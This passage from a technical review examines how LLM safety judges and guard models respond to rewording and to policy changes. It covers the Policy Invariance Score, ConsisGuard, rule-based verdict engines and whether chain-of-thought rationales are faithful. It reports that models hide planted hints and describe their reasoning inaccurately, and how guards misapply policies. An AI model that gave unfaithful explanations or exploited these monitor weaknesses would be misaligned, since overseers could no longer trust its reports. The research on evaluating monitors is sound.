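Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of behaviour. The strict policy treats sharing any user data as unsafe unless the user has authorised that exact recipient. The lenient policy treats it as unsafe if there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or if the disclosure causes significant harm.

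Each judge assessed 200 ASSEBench cases under both policies. ASSEBench has two human labels for each case, one under strict and one under lenient labelling instructions. The researchers call a case clear if the labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | All cases | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
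| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5 | 58.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0 | 31.3 | 34.0 |

Of the 516 changes, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges respond far more strongly to the policy (32 to 71%) than to rewording (an excess of at most 10.4%). These figures don't support the description in the paper's abstract of the two responses as having "comparable strength".

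It is less clear which part of the policy the judges respond to. The strict policy also tells the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one tells it to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. A judge that followed only this instruction, or only the policy's general tone, could produce the same one-way pattern without applying the six criteria.

The clear cases make this a serious possibility. People gave these cases the same label under strict and lenient instructions, so a judge that matched them would change its verdict on all of the ambiguous cases and none of the clear ones. Claude Haiku changed its verdict on 34% of the ambiguous cases and 31% of the clear ones, and DeepSeek changed its verdict on 68% of the clear ones. Some of these changes may have been correct if the researchers' policies differ more from each other than ASSEBench's labelling instructions do. Human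 labels made under the same two policies would show whether they were.

Another experiment suggests that a policy's tone may affect verdicts. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a note about its last review, changed 2.5 to 10.5% of verdicts. Of the 43 changes across the four small judges, 35 went from "safe" to "unsafe", perhaps because the details made the policy look more official and therefore stricter. These figures are not corrected for jitter, and DeepSeek's 5.0% is no higher than its jitter. Chance could explain the skew towards "unsafe" only if most of the unstable cases were ones the judges usually rated "safe".

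Evidence from outside safety shows that a judge's verdict can depend only weakly on what its rule says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench. Researchers reversed the criterion for judging each answer but left the answer unchanged, so every verdict should have reversed. Only 16.8% did for answers from the model Gemma, and 32.2% for answers from Llama. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand. A few may still be faulty, but that is unlikely to explain why more than two thirds of the verdicts did not reverse.

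A crossed design, like the one for regulatory rules, would separate the effects of tone and content. One policy could be strict about data sharing and lenient about deception, and the other could do the opposite, with the same default instruction in both. The judge would assess one borderline case of data sharing and one of deception under each policy. A judge that responded only to overall strictness could not reliably get all four verdicts right.

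### Why these judges moved when one-pass guards did not

LPG, the guard that cited the right rule but rarely followed it, changed 7.1% of its verdicts when a permissive rule replaced the violated one. The general judges changed 32 to 71% of theirs under a lenient policy. Differences between the models explain part of this gap. Developers train general models to follow the instructions in the prompt. Fixed-taxonomy guards such as Llama Guard 3 never received the rule, and LPG's training apparently included no examples in which a new rule made the same content acceptable.

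The tests also differ. In the LPG test, researchers replaced one rule in a list of five, and the right answer depended on comparing numbers. Weng and colleagues replaced the whole policy, including its instruction for doubtful cases, and their test involved no arithmetic. On the crossed cases, where tone gives no help, the general 8B judge that Sadhu and colleagues tested did no better than the guards when it had to answer immediately, and succeeded only when it could reason in writing first. The judges in the policy-invariance test return a verdict with a short rationale, and if the rationale comes after the verdict, it cannot have helped them reach it.

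The choice of cases also matters. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues gave four general models regulatory cases, then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another domain, or changed "must" to "must not". On average, each model changed only 7 to 9% of its verdicts, although all four gave the correct verdict in about 90% of cases with the original rule. Most cases evidently contained enough detail to suggest the verdict without the rule.

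In cases where deleting the rule had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, replacing the rule changed 73 to 100% of the verdicts. Selecting cases where the verdict had already changed once favours a high figure. The prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so the models sometimes didn't receive the relevant part. Even so, the difference suggests that general models use the rule mainly when the answer isn't apparent from the case alone. A policy may therefore strongly affect a judge's verdicts on borderline trajectories but hardly affect its verdicts on cases that look like obvious violations, including those the company's rule permits.

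### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a single number, the Policy Invariance Score (PIS), which runs from 0 to 1:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))

E is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites, counted as zero if negative. D is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that went from "unsafe" to "safe". U is the share of all verdict changes under the five rewrites that were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on a clear case under an equivalent rewrite. The researchers chose the multiplier 5 so that the worst judge would score close to zero.

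| Term | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4E | 0.4 × 0.011 = 0.0044 | 0 |
| 0.3(1 − D) | 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.0024 | 0 |
| 0.3U | 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.0540 | 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.0930 |
| Sum | 0.0608 | 0.0930 |
| PIS | 1 − 5 × 0.0608 = 0.70 | 1 − 5 × 0.0930 = 0.54 |

GPT-5.4-mini scores in the paper's "moderate" band and GPT-5.6 Sol in the lower "fragile" band, even though Sol did at least as well on both sides of the test. Unreasonable flips account for 89% of GPT-5.4-mini's loss and all of Sol's. Across the five judges, U ranges from 18% to 43%.

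U is not corrected for jitter, so some or all of it could be chance. Suppose a judge's flips were pure jitter, spread evenly over cases and rewrites. Three of the five rewrites are equivalent ones, and half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench cases were clear, so ½ × 3/5 = 30% of its flips would count as unreasonable. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, two thirds of the cases were clear, which gives 40%. The observed shares were 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Claude Haiku and 43% for DeepSeek, so only DeepSeek's exceeded the share expected from jitter alone. Sol had the same set-up as Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and its share of 31% was also below 40%.

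This calculation does not prove that the unreasonable flips are jitter. Jitter is probably rarer on clear cases than on ambiguous ones, and if so, chance would produce smaller shares and wording would account for some of the observed flips. But a U of 31% is not enough to show that Sol has a wording problem, particularly when its verdicts changed no more often after rewording than between identical runs. The score also depends on the sample. By the same calculation, a judge whose only fault was evenly spread jitter would score 0.55 on GPT-5.4-mini's mix of cases and 0.40 on DeepSeek's.

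U is also the share of flips that are unreasonable, rather than the share of verdicts, so a stable judge can score worse than an unstable one. A judge with 10 flips, 4 of them unreasonable, loses 0.60 from its score, while one with 200 flips, 40 of them unreasonable, loses only 0.30. The excess flip rates for clear cases are a better measure of how often wording changes a clear verdict. They are corrected for jitter and range from 2.7% to 6.5%.

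### The Judge Card

The score is one line of a reporting form called the Judge Card, which Weng and colleagues want benchmark developers to publish with their results. It records:

- the judge's exact version and the date of the test
- the policy, its strict and lenient variants, and the cases
- the output format and the settings for running the judge
- the number of identical reruns and the jitter
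- the excess flip rate for each rewrite, with margins of error
- the number and direction of strict-to-lenient changes
- the breakdown of flips into explainable and unreasonable ones
- the number of answers that software could not read

The details are more useful than the summary score, because a reader can use them to recalculate it with other weights or without U. The entry for unreadable answers matters a great deal for Gemini, which often returned text in the wrong format. Its excess flip rate is 7.6% and its score 0.41 if those answers are left out, but 26.6% and 0.03 if each counts as a flip. The paper's claim that judges differ by a factor of more than 20 comes from comparing GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70 with this 0.03. DeepSeek's 0.28 was the lowest score among the judges whose answers were all readable.

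A judge's score also depends on the date and the policy. When the researchers ran DeepSeek again with the same procedure, it scored 0.48, possibly because the provider had changed the model. Under the second policy, DeepSeek scored 0.66, the highest of the four small judges if Gemini's unreadable answers count against Gemini. A Judge Card therefore describes one version of a judge under one policy, and an operator who changes either needs a new card.

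### Attempts to reduce the effect of wording

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents RULERS, a method that converts a rubric (the written criteria for scoring a text) into a fixed specification before judging and adjusts the scores afterwards. The paper compares it with other methods under the original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase, all with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Scores from RULERS were generally stable, while scores from methods that used the raw rubric more directly tended to shift more. The advantage was smaller for short, simple rubrics. The tests scored writing quality, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for safety policies with exceptions.

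If a company locks its policy, rewording can't change the verdicts, but they may still depend on the wording it chose. Consistent verdicts under a locked policy therefore don't show whether the judge would reach the same verdicts if another company phrased the rule differently.

Another possible remedy is to clarify the rule, which should leave less room for different readings. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made language-model judges agree more with one another but not with people. The judges may have settled on a shared reading that the rule's author did not intend. Chakrabarti and colleagues clarified CoPE's training policies in a similar way but had people review the disagreements, which gives some protection against such a misreading.

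Asking models to pay more attention to the rule has not helped either. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues told five models to quote the most relevant clause before giving a verdict, aiming to make them use the rule rather than to reduce wording effects. No model became significantly more accurate, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on the cases where verdicts had been least sensitive to the rule. The new prompt also included the full rule instead of only its first 300 characters, so the result reflects both changes.

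Training could address the problem more directly. AdaGuard's training data includes reordered and renumbered policies, which should discourage a guard from relying on a rule's position but don't teach it that two phrasings can mean the same thing. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes further training on a judge's own outputs to address a related problem, in which the verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt. Judging each criterion separately also avoids that interference but takes more requests.

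Even the numbers on a scoring scale can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed a scale's numbering but kept each level's description. After they converted the scores back, agreement with the original scores was no higher than agreement between two identical runs in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. A company that renumbers its severity levels should therefore retest its judge, even if no definition has changed.

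Combining several judges might also reduce flips, because the judges in the policy-invariance test rarely flipped on the same cases. Weng and colleagues calculate that if three judges each flip independently with probability u, their majority verdict flips with probability at most 3u², or 1.9% for u = 8%. The calculation assumes that two judges have to flip to change the majority, which is true only if all three agreed beforehand. If the vote was two to one, a single flip can reverse it.

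The published agreement rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek split two to one on about 20% of cases. Allowing for those splits, their majority verdict would flip about 4.4% of the time. This would still be close to half the rate of a single judge, at three times the cost, but the researchers did not test majority voting. The operator could at least send cases with split votes to a person.

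## Whether explanation, rule and verdict agree with one another

A guard model's log entry is inconsistent if it fails either of two requirements named in *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026). Policy grounding requires the explanation to apply the policy correctly to the case, and decision entailment requires the verdict to follow from the explanation.

Take the 90-day retention rule and a record that an agent has kept for 400 days. The right verdict is "unsafe".

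| Rationale | Verdict | Policy grounding | Decision entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The limit is 500 days. The record is 400 days old, so it complies." | Safe | Fails | Holds |
| "The limit is 90 days. The record is 400 days old, so it breaks the rule." | Safe | Holds | Fails |
| "The limit is 500 days. The record is 400 days old, so it complies." | Unsafe | Fails | Fails |
| "The limit is 90 days. The record is 400 days old, so it breaks the rule." | Unsafe | Holds | Holds |

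A wrong verdict means that at least one of the two requirements has failed. A right verdict doesn't mean that both hold, because two errors can cancel out, as they do in the third row. An accuracy score would count that entry as a success.

The fourth row could still be unfaithful if the guard flags every case that mentions a former customer and chooses a rule to cite afterwards. LPG showed a similar weakness, since it cited the right rule but seldom followed a change in what the rule required.

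### Training the verdict to follow the rationale

Wang and colleagues study guards that write a rationale before their verdict. They call it under-enforcement when the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the rationale finds the content acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe". They chart how often each happens and report that their guard, ConsisGuard, reduces both, but they give no rates in the text.

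They do give average consistency scores. A language model scores policy grounding (S_pg) and decision entailment (S_de) from 1 to 10, and a weight λ combines them:

S_pec = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

ConsisGuard averages about 9.4, but an operator can't tell from that average how often the guard contradicts itself. Every output could have a trivial flaw, or 93% could be perfect and 7% could get the lowest possible score.

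To produce the training data, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, receives a message or answer, its correct label, and a policy covering 25 risk categories, then writes a rationale for the label. The researchers discard rationales with low consistency scores and train small Qwen2.5 models to reproduce the remaining rationales and their labels.

DeepSeek-R1 receives the verdict before it writes the rationale, so the rationale is a justification of that verdict, and the filter keeps the justifications that fit best. ConsisGuard writes its rationale before its verdict, but it learned to do so from rationales written after the verdict.

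The next stage works on the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues look for the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that most affect the rationale, and for those that most affect the verdict. They add up the average activations of each group to get two vectors, v_R for the rationale and v_Y for the verdict. Examples with high consistency scores supply reference vectors, v_R* and v_Y*, and training then penalises departures from them:

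L = ‖v_R − v_R*‖² + ‖v_Y − v_Y*‖² + η‖(v_Y − v_R) − (v_Y* − v_R*)‖²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its reference. The last term depends on the difference between the vectors. This term is zero if both drift by the same amount in the same direction, and 4η times the square of either drift if they drift equally in opposite directions. But the vectors are averages, so matching them doesn't guarantee that the verdict follows from the rationale in any particular case.

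The resulting guards are slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner, an earlier guard that also generates reasoning before its verdict. The table gives average F1 scores, in per cent, on five test sets of user prompts and five of AI answers.

| Guard | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-3B | 80.47 | 80.80 |
| ConsisGuard-3B | 80.96 | 81.11 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 80.82 | 81.22 |
| ConsisGuard-7B | 81.58 | 81.65 |

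All four gains are below one point, and the paper gives no margins of error. ConsisGuard-7B did better than GuardReasoner-8B on nine of the ten sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although several of those leads are also tiny.

Wang and colleagues also removed each training stage in turn from the 7B model. The last two columns give the consistency score out of 10.

| Version | F1, prompts | F1, answers | Consistency, prompts | Consistency, answers |
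|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 69.94 | 68.05 | 8.02 | 8.42 |
| Without the filtered rationales | 75.90 | 77.85 | 9.13 | 9.30 |
| Without the vector alignment | 81.10 | 80.78 | 9.11 | 9.09 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 81.65 | 9.39 | 9.41 |

The filtered rationales account for most of the improvement in accuracy. Aligning the vectors added 0.48 points of F1 on prompts and 0.28 points of consistency.

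The gain of 0.28 from aligning the vectors may be within the scorer's error. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B has identical F1 scores, but its consistency on prompts is 8.39 instead of 8.02. The paper doesn't explain this difference of 0.37, which is larger than the gain.

That other comparison also weakens the link between consistency and accuracy. A version trained with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that teaches a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, was more consistent than ConsisGuard on prompts (9.65 against 9.36) and on answers (9.71 against 9.42). But its F1 was 0.89 points lower on prompts and 0.77 points lower on answers.

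The printed instructions give the scorer the question, the rationale and the label, but not the policy, so a scorer that followed them could judge decision entailment but would have little basis for judging policy grounding. They also tell the scorer to deduct points for overlooking a type of harm or misreading the context, which are errors of accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that outputs with low consistency also have low F1, and present this as evidence for their theory. Part of that correlation may arise because the consistency score already includes deductions for inaccuracy.

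It is also unclear how far the results apply to a company's own rules, because every test used the same 25 risk categories. According to the text, the finished guard receives the policy with each case, but the printed prompt tells it to follow the risk categories without listing them. If that prompt is complete, ConsisGuard is a fixed-taxonomy guard, and its rationales can be grounded only in a policy it learned in training.

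### How people have checked the automatic checkers

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may inherit the biases of the model that produces them, and that broader human validation would strengthen the scores. Other researchers have compared similar automatic checks with human readers' judgments, mostly on small samples.

Huang and colleagues had two people review 128 items from the data behind their advisory guard, checking both the label and whether it agreed with the explanation. One reviewer accepted all 128 and the other accepted 127. Even with no errors in a sample this size, the true error rate could be about 2%. The review is reassuring about the data, but the sample contained almost no contradictions, so it can't show whether an automatic checker would detect one.

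*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a sample with more contradictions. It uses an automatic classifier to check general reasoning models for unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer, and for safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. Three people labelled 100 outputs, and the classifier agreed with their majority on 92.

That figure is less impressive than it seems because most outputs had no mismatch. The classifier reported 18 mismatches, and people agreed with it on 15. Of the 82 outputs it passed, they agreed on 77 and saw a mismatch in the other five. People therefore found 20 to 23 mismatches in total, and the classifier missed five of them, nearly a quarter. A classifier that always answered "no mismatch" would have agreed with people on 77 to 80 outputs.

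*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed check. The researchers asked twelve general language models which of two answers was better on criteria such as truthfulness and safety, and to give a rationale before each verdict. A smaller model then read each rationale and inferred which verdict it supported. To check the smaller model, the researchers showed 390 rationales to people who could not see the question or the answers. These people agreed with the model on 72% of the rationales. Where two people read the same rationale, they agreed with each other 92% of the time.

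The errors were all in the same direction. The table covers only rationales for verdicts that differed from the human label and shows which verdict a reader inferred from them.

| Reader | The judge's own, wrong verdict | The right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 2% |
| Automatic checker | 70% | 14% |

The automatic checker overestimated how often the judges' verdicts contradicted their rationales. According to the human readers, the rationale for a wrong verdict nearly always supported that verdict. Changing every verdict to match its rationale would have corrected only about 2% of these errors.

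Guards might behave differently, since these judges compared pairs of answers and were scored against one annotator's preference. But if the pattern holds for guards, most of their wrong verdicts come from misapplying the policy, and making rationales and verdicts agree can't improve accuracy much. That would fit ConsisGuard's small gains.

Agreement also depends on whether the judge writes its critique before or after its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges assess medical and scientific answers and used another language model to decide whether each critique supported its verdict. Consistency was higher in seven of eight settings when the judge wrote the verdict first. This should worry an auditor, because an operator who chose the order with the higher consistency score would usually choose the one in which the critique cannot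 have influenced the verdict.

A guard like AdaGuard, which writes a single analysis for all the rules it lists, is harder to check than one that records a separate finding for each rule. Feng and colleagues give the example of a failed tool call, which breaks a rule against attempting an operation but not a rule against completing it. The sentence "The agent tried to delete the file" shows that the agent broke the first rule, but not that it broke the second, so a checker has to compare the analysis with each rule separately.

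### Computing the verdict from recorded findings

Once a guard records its findings in a fixed form, ordinary software can compute the verdict from them, and the verdict can no longer contradict the findings. For the retention rule with its exemption for legal holds, a model might record two facts:

- retention period: 400 days
- legal hold: no

The program then applies the rule:

violation = (retention period > 90) and (legal hold = no)

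Decision entailment now holds by construction, so no language model is needed to score it. If the company raises the limit to 500 days, someone changes one number and the verdict on this record becomes "safe". The same findings also always give the same verdict. Song and colleagues used this method to work out the right answers for their image benchmark. The designs below use versions of it to make the decision itself.

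Mintong Kang and Bo Li introduced an early example, R2-Guard, in 2024. Trained classifiers estimate the probability that a message falls into each harm category. Weighted logical rules then connect the categories to one another and to the verdict "unsafe". One version considers every combination of true and false categories and multiplies each one's probability by e^w for every rule of weight w that it satisfies.

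Suppose the classifiers give "self-harm instructions" a probability of 0.9 and "unsafe" only 0.3, and the rule "self-harm instructions are unsafe" has a weight of 3. Only self-harm instructions with a safe verdict break the rule, so the guard model multiplies the probabilities of the other three combinations by about 20. After all four are rescaled to add up to one, the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.30 to 0.75. An auditor can repeat this arithmetic but cannot check whether the initial 0.9 was correct.

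SafetyAnalyst, which Li, Pyatkin and colleagues also introduced in 2024, uses a language model to list who might be affected if an AI system answered a request, what harms and benefits could result, and how likely, severe and immediate each would be. A formula with adjustable weights adds these up into a harmfulness score. A reader can dispute the list by objecting that a harm is far-fetched or that an obvious one is missing. But the weights express how much each kind of harm matters in general, and a company rule such as "Do not give discounts" doesn't fit easily into a balance of harms and benefits.

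Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, restrict what the deciding component can see but still use a trained model to decide. Their guard turns each policy into a set of directions in a numerical space and the case into a vector z of length one. If the columns of U_p are the directions for policy p, the evidence for that policy is

e_p = ‖U_pᵀz‖²

Each policy's evidence score lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the case's vector lies along that policy's directions. The component that gives the verdict receives only a summary of these scores, not the text of the case or the policies.

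PolicyMem guarantees that the verdict depends on the recorded scores, but those scores are a poor explanation of it. The summary of the scores doesn't preserve which score belongs to which policy, so a case with 0.9 for privacy and 0.1 for violence gets the same verdict as one with those two scores swapped, if the other scores match. Adding a policy can also change the verdict on an unrelated case, because the new score alters the summary. And an auditor can't tell from a score of 0.9 for privacy what the agent did with the data.

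Other recent systems, mostly for AI agents, use explicit rules. In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model translates a written policy into rules once, and a program then checks the agent's tool calls against them. *SOCpilot* (2026) uses a rule engine to check plans for responding to security incidents, because a language model doing the checking can decide differently from one run to the next, and someone would then have to audit its verdicts as well. This reason applies to guards generally.

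On a set of airline tasks, *NOMOS* performed about as well as a language model that checked each decision. Agents completed 47.6% of tasks in a single attempt with *NOMOS*'s compiled rules and 47.2% with the model as checker. They succeeded in all five attempts on 32% of tasks with the rules and 38% with the model, but this difference was not statistically significant. Runs with the model as checker took 74% longer.

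### A gate that never misapplied its policy

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tests the program that applies a policy separately from the labels it relies on. The system controls which of an organisation's documents an AI assistant may retrieve for a user. Each document is labelled with a sensitivity category and a list of permitted roles. The gate, a short program that applies the policy, allows access if the user's role is on the list. For sensitive documents, the user must also be assigned to the person concerned. A nurse can therefore open her own patients' charts but not those of other patients.

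Thornton and colleagues wrote labels for 105 documents from an imaginary clinic and created 24 users, giving 2,520 possible requests. The gate allowed 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. They rightly call this a correctness check, since any mismatch would have been a programming error.

They then let language models write the labels and kept everything else the same. All seven configurations, which used six models, produced wrong decisions. The table shows four of these configurations. The last column gives the number of decisions that changed when the model labelled the same documents five times.

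| Labels written by | Correct category | Correct access list | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly refused | Unstable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |

With GPT-5.4's labels, the gate refused 39% of the requests it should have allowed. With Claude Sonnet 5's labels, it allowed 2.8% of the requests it should have refused. For Sonnet, a majority vote over the five labellings led to 66 wrongly allowed requests, more than any single labelling did.

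Because the gate is a simple program, the researchers could trace these errors exactly by restoring one field of a label at a time to its original value and rerunning the gate. Every violation came from the access list. The models also chose the wrong category for 14 to 22% of documents, but those mistakes were harmless here, probably because most of them confused clinical with financial records, which the gate treats alike. The same mistakes would matter under a policy with different rules for the two.

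The poor results for access lists don't mean that models are equally bad at recording facts. A model can tell from a medical chart that it contains a diagnosis, but not whether the clinic lets billing staff read it. The models received general guidance about roles and had to guess the rest of the clinic's policy. Thornton and colleagues conclude that accountable people should write the policy and that models should at most draft the descriptive labels, an arrangement they have not yet tested. A guard that reports facts to a program has a task closer to assigning categories, which the models did correctly about four times in five. One person wrote all the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

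### What the program guarantees and what it leaves open

When a program computes the verdict, the log can contain everything that determined it: the findings, the version of the rules and the result. Anyone can run the program again and get the same verdict, so the log is guaranteed to explain faithfully how the findings led to it. A rationale written by a language model has no such guarantee. The guarantee does not cover how the findings themselves were produced. *VEPA* (2026), which enforces verified rules on agents, explicitly limits its claim of reproducibility to decisions made from a fixed description of the event.

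Errors in the description carry over to the verdict, and a rule that needs several findings gives the model several chances to make an error. Simple pattern matching cannot replace a model that can read. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports that hand-written rules for cloud software raised accuracy on unseen cases only from 48% to 56%. The rules brought no improvement in categories such as database access, where a harmful command can look just like a harmless one.

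The translation of the policy into code can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a missing exception or an incorrect rule produces an incorrect decision, however reliably the program runs. In *NOMOS*, two models translated the same airline policy into 10 and 15 rules, and the system's own check rejected one of the 15. Both sets performed about equally well on the test, but they can't both be a complete rule-by-rule copy of the policy. Translation errors are at least easier to find than a guard's errors, because an expert can read the rules once, before anyone uses them, and software can test them on thousands of invented cases.

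Some cases fall outside the rules. *VEPA* makes no decision on these and can pass them to a fallback, which its guarantee doesn't cover. If the fallback is a language model, the log should record whether each verdict came from the rules or the model, or an auditor will attribute the model's decisions to the program.

How much an auditor gains depends on which findings the model records. She can check "retention period: 400 days" against the database. But if the policy requires "reasonable authorisation" and the model records "authorisation reasonable: no", the program only copies the model's judgement into the verdict, and the auditor has the same doubts about that judgement as before. The verdict a model expects can also affect how it records plain facts. A model that has been given the rule and is likely to flag a case might record "legal hold: no" without checking. Operators can reduce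 this risk by giving the rule only to the program, not to the model that records the facts.

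## Whether the explanation produces the verdict

A guard model's rationale is causally faithful if the guard reaches its verdict through what the rationale states. Suppose a guard writes "The record is 400 days old and the limit is 90" and then returns "unsafe". If that comparison decided the verdict, changing the limit in the sentence to 500 should change the verdict to "safe".

Writing the rationale first makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. When the guard gives its verdict, its input contains the policy, the case and its own rationale, so it can still judge the case directly and make no use of the text. Write V(c, r) for the verdict on case c after rationale r. The rationale matters if another text r′, which supports the opposite conclusion, would have changed the verdict:

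V(c, r′) ≠ V(c, r)

If no such change of text affects the verdict, the rationale is idle, however well it fits.

### Why a chain of thought is not automatically an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four conditions. The table applies them to the retention case.

| Condition | The rationale "400 days old, limit 90" fails it if |
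|---|---|
| Causal relevance | the guard would give the same verdict after a text with a different limit |
| Causal dependence | the guard flagged the case for another reason, such as the words "former customer" |
| Completeness | the comparison mattered, but so did something the text omits, such as the customer's nationality |
| Soundness | the stated steps are wrong, as in "400 is less than 90" |

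Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model's actual reasoning may be bad. An auditor should drop the soundness condition, because a guard that misreads the limit and reports that misreading has given a faithful and very useful explanation.

General language models often fail the other conditions. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by recalling approximate sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

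The mismatch may arise because a model can work on a problem in several ways at once, while its written explanation follows only one. For example, a model may recall the square root of 144 directly and also recognise that 144 is 12 × 12. Deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its working would then leave the answer unchanged.

Much of this evidence concerns mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and Barez and colleagues mention a criticism that tests with planted answers can overstate the problem. The evidence supports their main conclusion, that a chain of thought needs testing before anyone relies on it as an explanation, but it doesn't show that every chain of thought is false. Many researchers skip the testing. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought, and 21.7% relied on the text as a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical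 AI, 14 of 35 did.

### Ways of testing a rationale

Researchers can intervene on the rationale, or look inside the guard while it writes.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resample: have the guard write a new rationale for the same case | Whether the verdict varies between rationales | If it doesn't, whether the text is idle or reaches the same conclusion every time |
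| Truncate: cut the rationale short and force a verdict | Where in the text the verdict changes | If it doesn't change, whether the guard had decided already or finished the reasoning without writing it |
| Corrupt: alter one step, such as the limit | Whether the verdict depends on that step | If it changes, whether the new meaning or the oddness of the text was responsible |
| Replace: insert a rationale from another case | Whether the text can override the case | Whether the guard depends as much on rationales it writes itself |
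| Probe: look for the verdict in the guard's internal activity | Whether information about the verdict is present early | Whether the guard uses that information |

Corrupting a step comes closest to the definition, but both possible results need careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would generate, so the verdict could change simply because the text is unfamiliar. A researcher can estimate this effect by also making edits that preserve the meaning, then count only the additional verdict changes caused by edits that alter it.

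An unchanged verdict is also ambiguous. Suppose someone changes "the limit is 90" to "the limit is 500" in the rationale, and the guard still returns "unsafe". It may have ignored the rationale, or it may have reread the policy and corrected the error. Correcting the error improves the verdict but makes the log inaccurate, because the log records a limit that the guard didn't apply.

### GuardReasoner with and without its rationale

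GuardReasoner is the guard researchers have examined most closely in this way. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained it to decide whether a user's request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The guard doesn't receive an operator's policy.

The researchers first gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with their correct labels and had it write the reasoning for each, in 3.6 steps on average. They then trained Llama models of three sizes to reproduce the reasoning and then the label. Like ConsisGuard, these guards learned to write a rationale before the verdict by imitating rationales written with the verdict already known.

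In the next stage, the guard answered each training example several times. Where some answers were right and others wrong, the researchers trained it to prefer a right answer, together with its reasoning, over a wrong one. Examples it got wrong more often received slightly more weight. As in OpenAI's training of gpt-oss-safeguard, only the label determined which answer counted as right.

Liu and colleagues present the rationales as explanations and offer a test of their value. Three people relabelled cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, after seeing its verdict and explanation. On harmful requests, the corrected labels raised the F1 of the largest GuardReasoner from 81.1% to 89.9%, but that of Llama Guard 3 only from 68.5% to 69.4%. Some of the original labels were surely wrong. But the reviewers saw only GuardReasoner's apparent errors, each with its argument beside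 it, so the procedure favoured GuardReasoner. The test shows that the explanations persuade people, but a rationale that had no effect on the verdict could also persuade them.

Liu and colleagues also credit the reasoning with higher accuracy. Their smallest model reached an average F1 of 81.0% after training on the rationales, compared with 74.7% for a model trained on the labels alone. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (June 2026), Na repeated this comparison under tighter control, training the same Llama model twice on GuardReasoner's data with the same settings and changing only whether the training text included the rationale. The table gives the average F1 over three training runs, in per cent.

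| Model | Parameters | With rationale | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The rationale made no measurable difference on the Llama model but hurt performance on the older T5 model, perhaps because errors in the generated text accumulated before the verdict. LeanGuard, Na's own guard, is a small classifier that generates no text and uses about a hundredth of the computing power of a reasoning guard.

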